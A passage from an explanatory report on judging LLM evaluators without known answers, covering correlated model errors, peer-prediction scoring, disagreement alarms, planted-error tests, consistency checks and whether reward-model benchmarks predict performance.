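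In another test, the researchers mixed six weaker judges with two they had picked beforehand as better, and the method gave those two the highest values of γ. It also raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The reference came from the same weighted method applied to all the data, so the improvement is less informative than it looks.

Xu and colleagues state that γ measures how well a judge discriminates relative to the ranking the model has learned, not objective correctness. Their model assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the quality scores *s* and the values of γ, and they leave shared biases to future work. If most judges favour long answers, *s* will partly measure length, and a judge that reliably picks the longer answer will get a high γ.

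### How often language models share errors

Independence is a poor assumption for language models, which learn from much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

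Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Choosing the best available judges may therefore make their errors less independent. The models in this study are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that newer models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

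Random guessing is a low bar, because test authors write some wrong answers to be tempting, and people fall for those too. Shared mistakes still affect voting, though. In the Colombian study, 98.4% of questions had a right answer from at least one of 15 models, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A team without an answer key couldn't simply use the best model, because it wouldn't know which one that was.

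Researchers often express the loss as a number of "effective votes", the number of independent judges who would provide as much evidence as the actual panel. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), then

effective votes = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between nine judges, which makes them equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shopping, combined models and prompts into 21 judges, which were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a new model family contributes more independent information than adding a new prompt.

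The formula also implies that the number of effective votes approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, so with a correlation of 0.36 even a thousand similar judges would be worth fewer than three independent ones. A team that treats 21 matching verdicts as independent evidence will therefore be far too confident. A panel can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its members.

Shared errors also distort the three-judge calculation. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.34 between families. If three judges were each 70% accurate and their errors had this correlation, each pair would agree on 72% of items, and the calculation would put their accuracy at 83%. Because every pair would agree equally often, the agreement rates would not reveal the overestimate.

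Some of the measured correlation may come from bad answer keys. If a label is wrong, all the judges who get the item right will seem to make the same error. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were "wrong" on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. The labels included "contradiction", as in the sentence-pair tasks on which people persistently disagree, so some of the 51 items may have had more than one reasonable answer. But only a very bad key could explain all the results. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models asked about features of the world's writing systems also all gave the same wrong answer on 172 of 3,000 items.

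Forecasts don't have this problem, because they can be checked against what happened. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' forecasting errors had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for people. The difference is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and the human figures come from different questions.

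There are exceptions. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks between the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. These correlations measure whether models struggled with the same tasks, not whether they gave the same wrong answers. But they suggest that a team should measure how independent its judges are instead of assuming that they are or aren't.

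### Rewarding what one judgement reveals about another

Another approach comes from economics, where researchers wanted to pay people for honest opinions that nobody could verify. Paying people for agreeing with one another doesn't work, because if reviewers call 90% of papers sound, someone who always answers "sound" without reading anything will agree with them 90% of the time.

Peer prediction, which Miller and colleagues proposed in 2005, instead rewards a report for how well it predicts another person's report on the same item. A later version of the idea measures how much better we can predict the second report once we have seen the first. If *x* is the judgement being scored and *y* is a peer's, then

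score = log P(*y* given *x*) − log P(*y*)

Suppose reviewers call half of all papers flawed. If Ana calls a paper flawed, the chance that Ben does too rises to 80%. When Ben does call it flawed, Ana scores log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68. When he doesn't, she scores log₂(0.2/0.5) = −1.32. If the same holds when she calls a paper sound, her average is 0.8 × 0.68 − 0.2 × 1.32 = 0.28. A reviewer who always answers "sound" averages zero, since that answer doesn't change what we expect from Ben.

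This average is the mutual information between the two sets of judgements. It depends on how well Ana's judgements predict Ben's, not on whether they are right. If Ana swapped her labels, calling sound papers flawed and flawed papers sound, her judgements would predict Ben's just as well and her score would be the same.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to written peer reviews with a method called GEM. A language model estimates the probability of one review's text, first without and then with a second review of the same paper as context. The second review's score is the increase in log probability. Because two reviews could predict each other through style alone, another model first rewrites both in a standard form. A variant, GEM-S, also includes the paper's abstract as context for both estimates, so a review doesn't score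 higher for repeating the abstract.

The researchers compared GEM with asking GPT-4o, now an old model, to rate the reviews. Their first test used about 180 reviews that students had written of one another's project proposals. An instructor had graded the reviews A, B or C. On this test, GPT-4o's ratings correlated slightly better with the instructor's grades (0.54) than GEM-S (0.48) or GEM (0.43) did.

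GEM did better in a test where the researchers altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Some changes removed information, and others only reworded or padded the text. The figures below are changes in average score, in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o's rating | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.41 |
| Deleted sentences replaced with plausible filler | −0.42 | −0.21 |
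| Whole review replaced with one based only on the abstract | +0.72 | −0.57 |
| Reworded by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Padded with meaningless sentences | +0.11 | −0.07 |

GPT-4o gave much higher ratings to reviews by a model that had seen only the abstract than to reviews by people who had presumably read the paper. GEM-S lowered the scores of the model's reviews. It also did not reward padding, as the human evaluators at NeurIPS had.

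Xu and colleagues then used GEM to compare reviews by language models with reviews by people. Several models scored above the human average. But when they also gave the scoring model a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviews scored highest. Much of the models' lead had apparently come from repeating what the authors had already said.

The method can give too little credit for original points. Review A, the thorough one from the beginning, would probably score well because other reviewers are likely to mention some of the same points. Review B's objection that nobody needed the question answered might get no credit if no one else had thought of it, even if it was the most important point about the paper. Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that reviewers of the same paper mostly raise different points, so this would happen often.

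GEM's theory also assumes that, for any given paper, the two reviews are independent. Xu and colleagues warn that if all the reviewers submitted reviews written by GPT-4o, GEM might give GPT-4o the highest score. The reference reviews can be imperfect, but they must contain original information from people.

### What disagreement can prove

Some conclusions need no assumption about independence. If two judges give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 30 of 100 such questions, they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, so at least one of them was wrong on 15 or more. A team that requires 90% accuracy can conclude that at least one judge falls short.

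This reasoning stays correct when judges share errors. In the example with two identical judges, each disagreed with Judge 3 on 42% of items, so either Judge 3 or the identical pair must have been wrong on at least 21%. This bound holds even though the estimated accuracies of 100%, 100% and 58% were wrong.

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns the idea into a general procedure. It checks every possible combination of correct answers to see whether all the judges could meet a required standard, and raises an alarm if no combination allows it. In principle, there are no false alarms, provided that the questions have correct answers.

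The paper's example seems to contain a mistake. Two graders compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers and chose A, B or a tie each time. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that, whatever the correct answers were, the graders could not both have been right on more than half the items of each type. The table lists their grades and one possible set of correct answers for which both graders were right on more than half of each type.

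| Grades (first grader, second grader) | Number of pairs | Possible correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | 3 | A |
| Tie, A | 1 | A |
| A, B | 2 | B |
| B, B | 10 | B |
| Tie, B | 6 | B for four, tie for two |
| Tie, tie | 3 | Tie |

With these answers, the first grader is right on 3 of the 4 As, 10 of the 16 Bs and all 5 ties. The second is right on every A and B and on 3 of the 5 ties. Both pass, so the alarm should not have gone off. The graders did fall short when the paper compared them with human experts' majority votes, but that can't be shown from their disagreements alone. The error is in the example, and the argument about two judges and 100 items still holds.

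Even a correct alarm can't identify which judge is at fault or confirm that the judges are good. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) stresses that two judges who disagree can't both be perfect, but two who agree on everything could be right on every item, wrong on every item or anywhere in between.

The alarm also works only if each item has one correct answer, so a team would first have to remove items with several reasonable ratings or write instructions that settle which rating is correct.

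### Models that judge judges

A meta-judge is a model that reads another judge's verdict and reasoning and decides whether they are sound. It can therefore find errors in reasoning that a comparison of verdicts would miss. If a judge rejects a calculation on the grounds that 17 × 24 is 398, a meta-judge can do the multiplication, get 408, and identify the judge's mistake.

The survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* describes several designs, including one in which a group of models scores each judgement against a rubric, combines the scores by averaging, voting or discussion, and discards judgements that score below a threshold. The survey reports that this raised precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges. Some of the benefit of such filtering may come from dropping difficult cases, which someone still has to judge.

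In another design, one model answers questions, judges its own answers, judges those judgements, and is then trained on the results. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of chatbot answers, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. An LLM judges the answers in that benchmark, so the gain could partly reflect answers that appeal more to LLM judges.

Meta-judges do less to correct biases that the models share. According to the survey, one study found that they were about as consistent as single judges in tests for bias, and only modestly less likely to favour an answer because of its position. A meta-judge that also favours long answers will not flag a verdict for the longer one. The models in these studies are old, and a current one would catch more mistakes in reasoning, but checking it with another model would bring back the regress.

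### A shared bias looks the same as the truth

The three-judge calculation doesn't use the meaning of the question. It estimates the judges' accuracy on some hidden yes-or-no property that would explain their agreements, which may not be the property they were asked about. Suppose three judges are asked whether peer reviews are useful, but really respond to whether the reviews are long. They detect length with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% and make independent mistakes. Their agreements will be 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62, as in the first example. If half of the long reviews and half of the short ones are useful, all three judges are right about usefulness only 50% of the time.

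More items would only make the three numbers more precise, and more judges with the same preference would only confirm them. The test that becomes possible with four judges would not help either, because their errors in judging length are independent. Dawid and Skene's method would have the same problem, and so would the judge-aware ranking and GEM if the reference judgements shared the bias.

Any solution needs information from outside the judges' verdicts. That information can include general knowledge, such as Hui and Walter's assumption that the standard test is of some use, and knowledge of how the judges work. Agreement between an X-ray and a blood test is better evidence than agreement between two skin tests. Likewise, a language model's verdict is better supported by a matching result from running code than by a matching verdict from another language model.

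The most direct solution is to find the correct answers for some items, and a few may be enough. In the example with two identical judges and an independent one, all 70% accurate, the calculation implied that the identical judges were always right. They would then be right in every disagreement with Judge 3, but they are right in only half. If experts carefully check ten of these disagreements, the chance that the identical judges are right in all ten is about one in a thousand.

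The team should also check some of the items on which all the judges agree, because agreement can't reveal errors that every judge makes. In the same example, all three judges are wrong on 9% of items and right on 49%, so about one in six of their unanimous verdicts is wrong. Checking twenty of these verdicts at random would give the team a 97% chance of finding at least one error.

These checks help only if whoever makes them doesn't share the judges' bias. Experts who also overrate long reviews would confirm the judges' mistakes. To test for a suspected preference like this one, the team could instead lengthen some reviews without adding substance and see whether the verdicts change.

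## Can a judge be tested on cases made for the purpose?

Lengthening a review without adding substance is one example of a more general method, in which someone deliberately damages a paper or review and checks whether a judge can tell the damaged version from the original. A judge that can't has failed, even if nobody knows what score either version deserves, because the damaged one is known to be worse. Planted-error tests use this method. A related group of tests damages nothing and checks only whether a judge contradicts itself.

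### How to build a planted-error test

Suppose we want to test an LLM that reviews scientific papers. We choose a paper on class sizes. Its results table gives an average score of 72 for pupils in small classes and 65 for pupils in large ones, and its abstract concludes that small classes did better.

1. Pick a claim that the paper depends on, here that small classes did better.
2. Change the text so that it conflicts with the rest of the paper. We rewrite the abstract to say that large classes did better and leave the table alone.
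3. Record the original passage, the new passage and the reason the new one is wrong.
4. Have a person check that the change really created an error and that the passage still reads naturally.
5. Give the LLM the original and the damaged paper separately, without mentioning the test, and see whether its review of the damaged one points out the contradiction.

*FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, automates the first three steps. A language model lists a paper's main claims, alters the text to undermine one of them, and explains the error. From 623 papers, GPT-5 produced 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 4,025.

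The undamaged originals matter as much as the damaged copies, because a reviewer that reported a contradiction in every abstract would catch every planted one. If a reviewer reports contradictions in 80 of 100 damaged abstracts and in 30 of the 100 originals, the planted errors explain only about 50 of the 80 reports.

Some errors also matter more than others. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) first had a model contradict randomly chosen sentences, but some of these were claims in the abstract and others were minor technical details. They then had a model map each paper as a network of claims, evidence and methods, and measured an error's severity by its number of steps from a main claim. This gave them 1,164 damaged versions of 257 papers. The review systems they tested were generally less likely to catch an error the further it was from a main claim. This is consistent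 with distance measuring severity, but papers also repeat their main claims, which may make contradictions of them easier to spot.

Because there were so many reviews to mark, Teo and colleagues used another LLM, o3, to decide whether each review had found the planted error. This again relies on an unvalidated judge, but its task is much easier because it is given the original and altered passages and only has to check for a match. On unaltered papers, where the answer should always be no, o3 was right 99.9% of the time. It recognised 86.8% of the errors that the researchers' own system had correctly reported, so the system's measured catch rates are probably a little too low.

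A planted-error test compares an item only with a damaged copy of itself. If we delete the point about the formula from Review A, a good judge should prefer the original. But no change to Review A will show whether it is better than Review B.

### A fictitious manuscript

Researchers tested human reviewers on purpose-made cases long before language models. Callaham and colleagues (1998) studied 395 reviewers at a journal over three and a half years. Editors rated each review from 1 to 5, and 124 of the reviewers also reviewed a fictitious manuscript with known flaws. The researchers compared the number of flaws each of these reviewers reported with the average rating of that person's reviews.

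Editors' ratings of reviewers had a correlation of 0.53 with the number of flaws the reviewers reported, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones. The ratings therefore help identify who finds errors. Two measures that are easier to collect, how often a reviewer recommended acceptance and how often the editor's decision matched the recommendation, were poor predictors of how many flaws a reviewer found.

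A correlation of 0.53 means the ratings account for only about 28% of the variation in flaws reported. The true relationship is probably stronger, since one manuscript is a noisy measure of anyone's ability to find flaws. But some of the correlation could come from editors rewarding length. Reviewers who find more flaws presumably write more, and the padding trial by Goldberg and colleagues showed that people overrate long reviews. The comparison also uses reviewers' general records, so it doesn't show whether an editor can pick the better of two reviews of the same manuscript.

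### Damage in controlled steps

A tester can also damage a text by degrees. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026), a paper from a student research workshop at the computational linguistics conference ACL, uses this method to compare automatic metrics, which are formulas or models that score a text by its similarity to a reference. A language model rewrites each reference at six levels of damage, from a harmless paraphrase (level 0) to severe fabrication (level 5). If the reference says that a bridge opened in 1902 to carry trams, level 0 might say that trams began crossing the new bridge in 1902, and level 5 might describe a tunnel that closed in 1950. A good metric's scores should fall as the damage increases.

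A metric's quality is measured by the correlation between its scores and the damage levels, with the sign reversed because a good metric gives lower scores to more damaged texts. Eigler and colleagues ranked a range of metrics by this measure, then by the usual one, which is the correlation between a metric's scores and human ratings of real outputs. If the two rankings match, the damaged texts can be used in place of human ratings to test metrics.

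For questions about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian topics, the correlation between the two rankings exceeded 0.9 in several set-ups. It was lower and more erratic elsewhere. For English-to-Czech translation, it ranged from 0.28 to 0.49. For summaries, it depended heavily on which model damaged them. With examples in the prompt, it was 0.83 for Qwen 3, 0.47 for Llama 4 Scout and 0.04 for Llama 3.3. A team with no human ratings could not have known which of these models to use.

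The high correlation for Czech-to-Ukrainian translation, 0.945, is also less impressive than it looks. One family of metrics discards Cyrillic letters by default, so it fails on Ukrainian. Any sensible procedure would rank those metrics near the bottom, which makes the two rankings easier to match.

In *WarrantScore*, Mori, Tanaka and colleagues (2026) tested measures of how well peer reviews support their claims. Their own measure is based on the warrant, the often unstated assumption that connects a piece of evidence to a claim. If a reviewer recommends rejection because many people have already studied the topic, the warrant is that journals shouldn't publish more work on well-studied topics. An LLM rates how plausible each warrant is. The average rating over all claims is the "warrant rate", and multiplying it by the number of words in the review gives the WarrantScore.

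The researchers compared 500 reviews labelled sufficient with 500 labelled deficient, then lengthened all 1,000 by appending summaries of their existing content. A good measure should give sufficient reviews higher scores, and the padding should not affect those scores. The table also includes a model trained to predict people's ratings.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings | Sufficient / deficient reviews | Original / padded reviews |
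|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant rate | 0.18 | 0.28 / 0.23 | 0.26 / 0.27 |
| WarrantScore | 0.27 | 115 / 95 | 105 / 175 |
| Trained model | 0.49 | 1.59 / 1.77 | 1.68 / 1.05 |

The model that agreed best with people gave higher scores to the deficient reviews, and padding sharply lowered its scores. Padding raised WarrantScore by two-thirds, and some rise was inevitable because the formula includes word count. Only the warrant rate passed both tests. It passed the padding test because the researchers used a strict 1% significance threshold and the p-value was 0.02, but the change was tiny anyway.

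On another dataset, most of WarrantScore's agreement with human ratings came from length. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.82, but word count alone gave 0.77, and replacing the LLM's ratings of the warrants with random numbers still typically gave 0.79.

The padding half of this test is more trustworthy than the half that uses deficient reviews. Mori and colleagues commissioned the padding, so they knew it was meant to add nothing. But they did not introduce the flaws in the deficient reviews. A language model labelled those reviews from their text, without seeing the papers' titles or abstracts. When the trained model preferred the "deficient" reviews, either the trained model or the labels could have been wrong.

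### Severe cases as a safeguard

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, used invented cases to check that it wasn't making its judges too lenient. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 21 LLM evaluators that look for failures such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or mathematical errors. False alarms overwhelmed the analysts who receive the evaluators' flags. On a benchmark of 2,482 invented exchanges, the evaluators raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were right.

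The team rewrote many of the instructions so that judges would fail a response only for clear violations, chose a judge model for each evaluator, and ran most judges several times, flagging a response only if it failed every run. After these changes, 43 of the 88 flags were correct (49%), up from 0.6%.

An evaluator could avoid false alarms by never flagging anything. To guard against this, the team wrote 570 cases with unmistakable failures and had people confirm each one. Individual evaluators caught between 73% and 100% of their severe cases before the changes, and all of them caught 100% afterwards.

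The improvement in precision is probably real, although the team audited the two sets of flags differently. The team checked all 88 later flags by hand but dismissed some of the 4,002 earlier ones by fixed rules, which could have discarded genuine failures. Even if the audit had missed nine out of ten genuine failures among the earlier flags, the earlier precision would have been only 6%.

The 100% is weaker evidence because the team chose its final settings partly by how well those settings did on these same cases, and required perfect capture from the most safety-critical evaluators. Some evaluators also had very few cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as low as 73.5%.

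More importantly, testing only on severe cases doesn't show how many moderate ones the judge misses. Suppose a single run catches an obvious violation 99% of the time and a less obvious one 60% of the time. If three independent runs must all catch a violation before it is flagged, the chance of a flag is 0.99³ = 97% for the obvious violation but 0.6³ = 22% for the other. Repeated runs of one model are rarely fully independent, so the real loss would be smaller, but a test made up of obvious violations would hardly show it. Rohlfs and colleagues say that the set doesn't measure performance on moderate or borderline cases. They accept this trade-off because separate safeguards protect students in real time, and cases on which the runs disagree stay on record at lower priority.

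### Tests that need no known answer

Some tests use undamaged cases and check whether the judge follows a principle that any competent judge should follow. The simplest is to ask the judge the same question again. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google's guidance on auditing LLM judges starts with this check and treats large swings in scores as a sign that the scoring instructions are too ambiguous.

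When a judge compares two answers, a tester can also swap their order. A judge that prefers whichever answer comes first is responding to position. With three or more answers, a tester can check whether the judge's preferences are transitive. A judge that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* combines the last two checks in a test called SAGE. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. One score is the share of pairs on which swapping the order changes the verdict. The other is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing the last verdict would make the ranking consistent.

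The best models tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are now old, failed to keep consistent preferences in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases, where one model had written all six answers and the answers were therefore similar in quality. People did no better, giving inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs in complex tasks. Having a judge write its own criteria before comparing the answers reduced the share of inconsistent pairs by 16.1%.

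Across thirteen models, the two scores correlated at 0.79 to 0.89 with performance on two benchmarks with known answers. Consistency can therefore be a useful guide to accuracy. But strong models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate than weak ones, so this correlation could arise even if consistency were a poor guide to choosing between two good judges. The correlation could also disappear if developers trained judges to pass the test.

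Probability forecasts allow more elaborate checks. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr looked for contradictions in models' answers on tasks where people can't easily tell whether an answer is right. For example, they found that a chess engine could give opposite evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records that got better and then worse, although a record can only improve.

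*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) measures how serious such contradictions are by the profit a trader could make from them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 60% chance that it won't. A trader can sell the forecaster two tickets for $0.60 each, one that pays $1 if the bill passes and one that pays $1 if it fails. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whether or not the bill passes, for a profit of $0.20. If the two probabilities added up to 101% instead of 120%, the profit would be only one cent.

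A forecaster can be consistent and still badly wrong. If someone in a desert gives a 100% chance of rain for every day next year and answers every related question accordingly, no one can make a guaranteed profit by betting against them, but their forecasts will be wrong on most days.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that gives every paper 5 points gets a perfect result by SAGE's formulas, because a ranking in which everything ties contains no contradictions. Real judges can be nearly as consistent. In Tiwari (2026), *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, a small model repeated its exact score on 97.3% of answers, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with human ratings.

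Combining different tests rules out more bad judges. The table gives the results for three imaginary judges of papers.

| Test | Gives every paper 5 | Scores by length | Checks only the arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats its own verdicts | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ignores the order of papers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ranks papers consistently | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Ignores padding | Pass | Fail | Pass |
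| Notices a wrong sum | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Notices an unsupported conclusion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Failing any of these tests is a good reason to distrust a judge, but passing them all shows only that the judge lacks the faults someone thought to test for. The judge that checks only arithmetic, for example, passes every test except the one in the last row. Testers can add a test for any flaw that clearly makes a paper worse, but they will struggle to write one for whether the paper's question was worth asking.

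### Are made-up flaws like real ones?

A judge might catch planted errors because they are easier to find than real ones. Two studies tested the same system on both kinds.

| System and measure | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Teo and colleagues' reviewer: share caught | Over 70% (most severe) | 16–26% |
| GPT-5.4 on newspaper articles: score for finding wrong words | 52.0% | 16.9% |
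| GPT-5.4 on newspaper articles: score for finding wrong sentences | 43.8% | 10.6% |

The comparison by Teo and colleagues exaggerates the difference between planted and real errors. The real errors came from withdrawn papers, mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted ones were in AI papers, the kind the system was built to review. The withdrawal notes were also sometimes vague. One gave the reason as a flaw in "Lemma 9", and the system had flagged that lemma's proof as unconvincing, but strict marking didn't count this as a match. Strict marking produced the 16% figure, and more lenient marking produced the 26%.

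The newspaper figures come from Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text*. They categorised the errors in 234 published corrections from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, then planted errors from seven of the most common categories in other Nikkei articles. In one article, they changed the location of the 1994 football World Cup from America to Brazil. The scores are F1 scores, which are high only if a model finds most of the errors and raises few false alarms. These figures are harder to dismiss because the real and planted errors were of similar types and came from the same newspaper, so differences in subject can't explain much of this gap.

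Iwamoto and colleagues suggest that real errors depend more on unstated background knowledge and are more complex than a swapped word. Another likely reason is that newspapers print corrections only for errors that their writers and editors missed, whereas planted errors haven't been selected this way. Real corrections are therefore the better test for a judge meant to catch what people overlook, though planted errors may be a fair test for one that checks unedited drafts.

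Planting an error can also fail. Iwamoto and colleagues found 30 altered articles that contained no factual error, so a judge was right to pass them. Teo and colleagues had people read 50 of their planted contradictions. The readers thought only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but 34% didn't fit the sentences around them. That poor fit could alert a reviewer who hadn't understood the paper.

Some planted errors are hard to find, though. In an early experiment by Liu and Shah, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), language models found the errors planted in 7 of 13 computer science papers. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) reports that automatic reviewers failed to detect breaks planted in the reasoning of nearly 150 full papers. In *ProReviewer*, the best of several automatic reviewers mentioned only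 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers. It had noted some of the others while reading but left them out of its final review.

Made-up errors can also look convincing one at a time but be unrepresentative as a set. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) had people guess whether faulty programs came from students or a language model. They took 83.7% of the model's programs for human work and rated its errors more plausible than the students'. But over two-thirds of the model's errors were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, both textbook kinds, while 28.3% of the students' programs had errors outside the standard categories. A marking tool tested only on the model's programs would look better prepared for a classroom than it was.

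Invented errors can match real ones more closely when researchers can observe plenty of real errors. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) imitated the mistakes that language models make in step-by-step reasoning. Given 10,000 attempts at each point where a model had gone wrong, the method reproduced nearly all of the model's actual mistakes. Few people who test peer reviewers or programme evaluators have that many real errors to copy.

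If planted errors are generally easier to catch than real ones, a judge that misses them will probably miss real ones too, so a poor result is more informative than a good one. Teo and colleagues make this argument about the systems that did badly on their benchmark. A test with planted errors can also identify the best system but exaggerate its lead. Teo and colleagues' own system caught four times as many of the most severe planted errors as its nearest rival, but only 1.4 to 1.8 times as many of the real ones.

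A team that added even a few dozen real errors to a test would get a rough idea of how far to discount the results on planted errors. Real errors can be found in published corrections, withdrawn papers, and a company's own records of past failures. MagicSchool could not easily do this, because the failures it most wanted to catch were too rare in its production data to measure directly.

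## How is an evaluation judged when the outcome comes late or never?

An evaluation can be judged by its predictive validity, which is how well its verdicts forecast a later outcome that matters. For example, a funder choosing between two research proposals wants to know which project will succeed, and may have to wait five years to find out. The funder can then check the reviewers' scores against the results. This test is attractive because nobody has to say what the verdict should have been. Until the outcome arrives, the funder can at best rule out some evaluators, such as any whose own forecasts contradict each other.

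### Looking back at old verdicts

Suppose reviewers score 1,000 proposals and the funder pays for the top 200. Five years later, the correlation between the funded projects' scores and their success is only 0.26. Those projects all had high scores, so the scores varied too little to predict much, and this makes the reviewers look nearly useless. Nobody knows what the other 800 projects would have achieved.

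Statisticians can correct for this. If *r*ₛ is the correlation among the selected projects, and *k* is the standard deviation of their scores divided by the standard deviation of everyone's, then the correlation for all the proposals is about

*r* = (*r*ₛ / *k*) / √(1 − *r*ₛ² + *r*ₛ² / *k*²)

When scores follow a bell curve, *k* for the top fifth is about 0.47, which gives a correlation of 0.50, so the reviewers were much better than they appeared.

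The correction assumes that scores relate to success in the same way among the rejected proposals as among the funded ones, and that the funder chose by score alone. If the funder also accepted some low-scoring proposals because a member of staff knew that the applicants were exceptional, those projects will tend to succeed, and scores could correlate negatively with success among funded projects. A more dependable solution is to fund a few low-scoring proposals chosen at random. This will probably waste some money, but the funder learns how well the kind of proposal it usually rejects performs.

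Success also has to be measured, and research is often measured by citations. Papers are cited partly because they are important and partly because their topic is fashionable. Suppose citations correlate at 0.5 with importance and 0.7 with fashion, and that importance and fashion are unrelated. Judge A's scores correlate at 0.6 with importance and not at all with fashion, while Judge B's correlate at 0.1 with importance and 0.6 with fashion. If nothing else connects the scores to citations, Judge A's correlation with citations is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and Judge B's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.47. Someone who validated the judges against citations would therefore choose Judge B, even though its scores are only weakly correlated with importance.

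Verdicts can also change the outcomes they are supposed to predict. If an editor accepts papers by tossing a coin, the accepted papers may still collect more citations than the rejected ones because more people read the journal, and the coin will seem to have predicted them. Conversely, if an inspector says that a bridge will collapse within a year and engineers repair it, the bridge stands and the inspector's record shows a false alarm. Evaluators can separate a forecast from its effects by recording verdicts that nobody acts on, which is fine for proposals but would be dangerous for bridges.

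### Do benchmark scores predict how well a reward model works?

Developers of language models can avoid some of these problems because they can use an evaluator and see the results without waiting years. They can also try evaluators they would normally reject.

The evaluators here are reward models, which rate the quality of each answer with a single number. They learn from answers that people or other models have ranked. Developers use them in two main ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model scores a language model's answers during training, which makes the kinds of answers that score highly more common.

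Running a full training experiment for every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare them on a benchmark that tests whether they score good answers above bad ones. This comparison is useful only if benchmark scores predict how the reward models perform in use. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first such benchmark, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reported that, among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

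In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor to RewardBench and tested its predictions. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most prompts have one good answer and three bad ones, so a reward model that guesses is right 25% of the time. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Many earlier benchmarks instead took their prompts from the same tests that developers later use to measure the trained model, which could make the benchmarks look more predictive than they are. The "ties" area has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring one right answer to another.

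To test best-of-N sampling, the researchers had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best answer to each prompt, and marked only the selected answers. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with these results.

That correlation is strong, but the reward models ranged widely in quality, so it doesn't show how well the benchmark separates the best ones. The same limit applies when LLM judges rank very unequal systems.

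RLHF was a much harder test of the benchmark. The researchers used 17 reward models to train the same starting model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, and averaged each trained model's results over nine tasks. The starting model scored 54.1, and a comparable model trained on the same kind of preference data by a simpler method scored 60.3. Very poor reward models led to poor results, so the benchmark helped somewhat to weed them out. But reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced trained models about as good as the comparison model, so a developer would have gained almost nothing by paying more for a higher-scoring reward model within that range.

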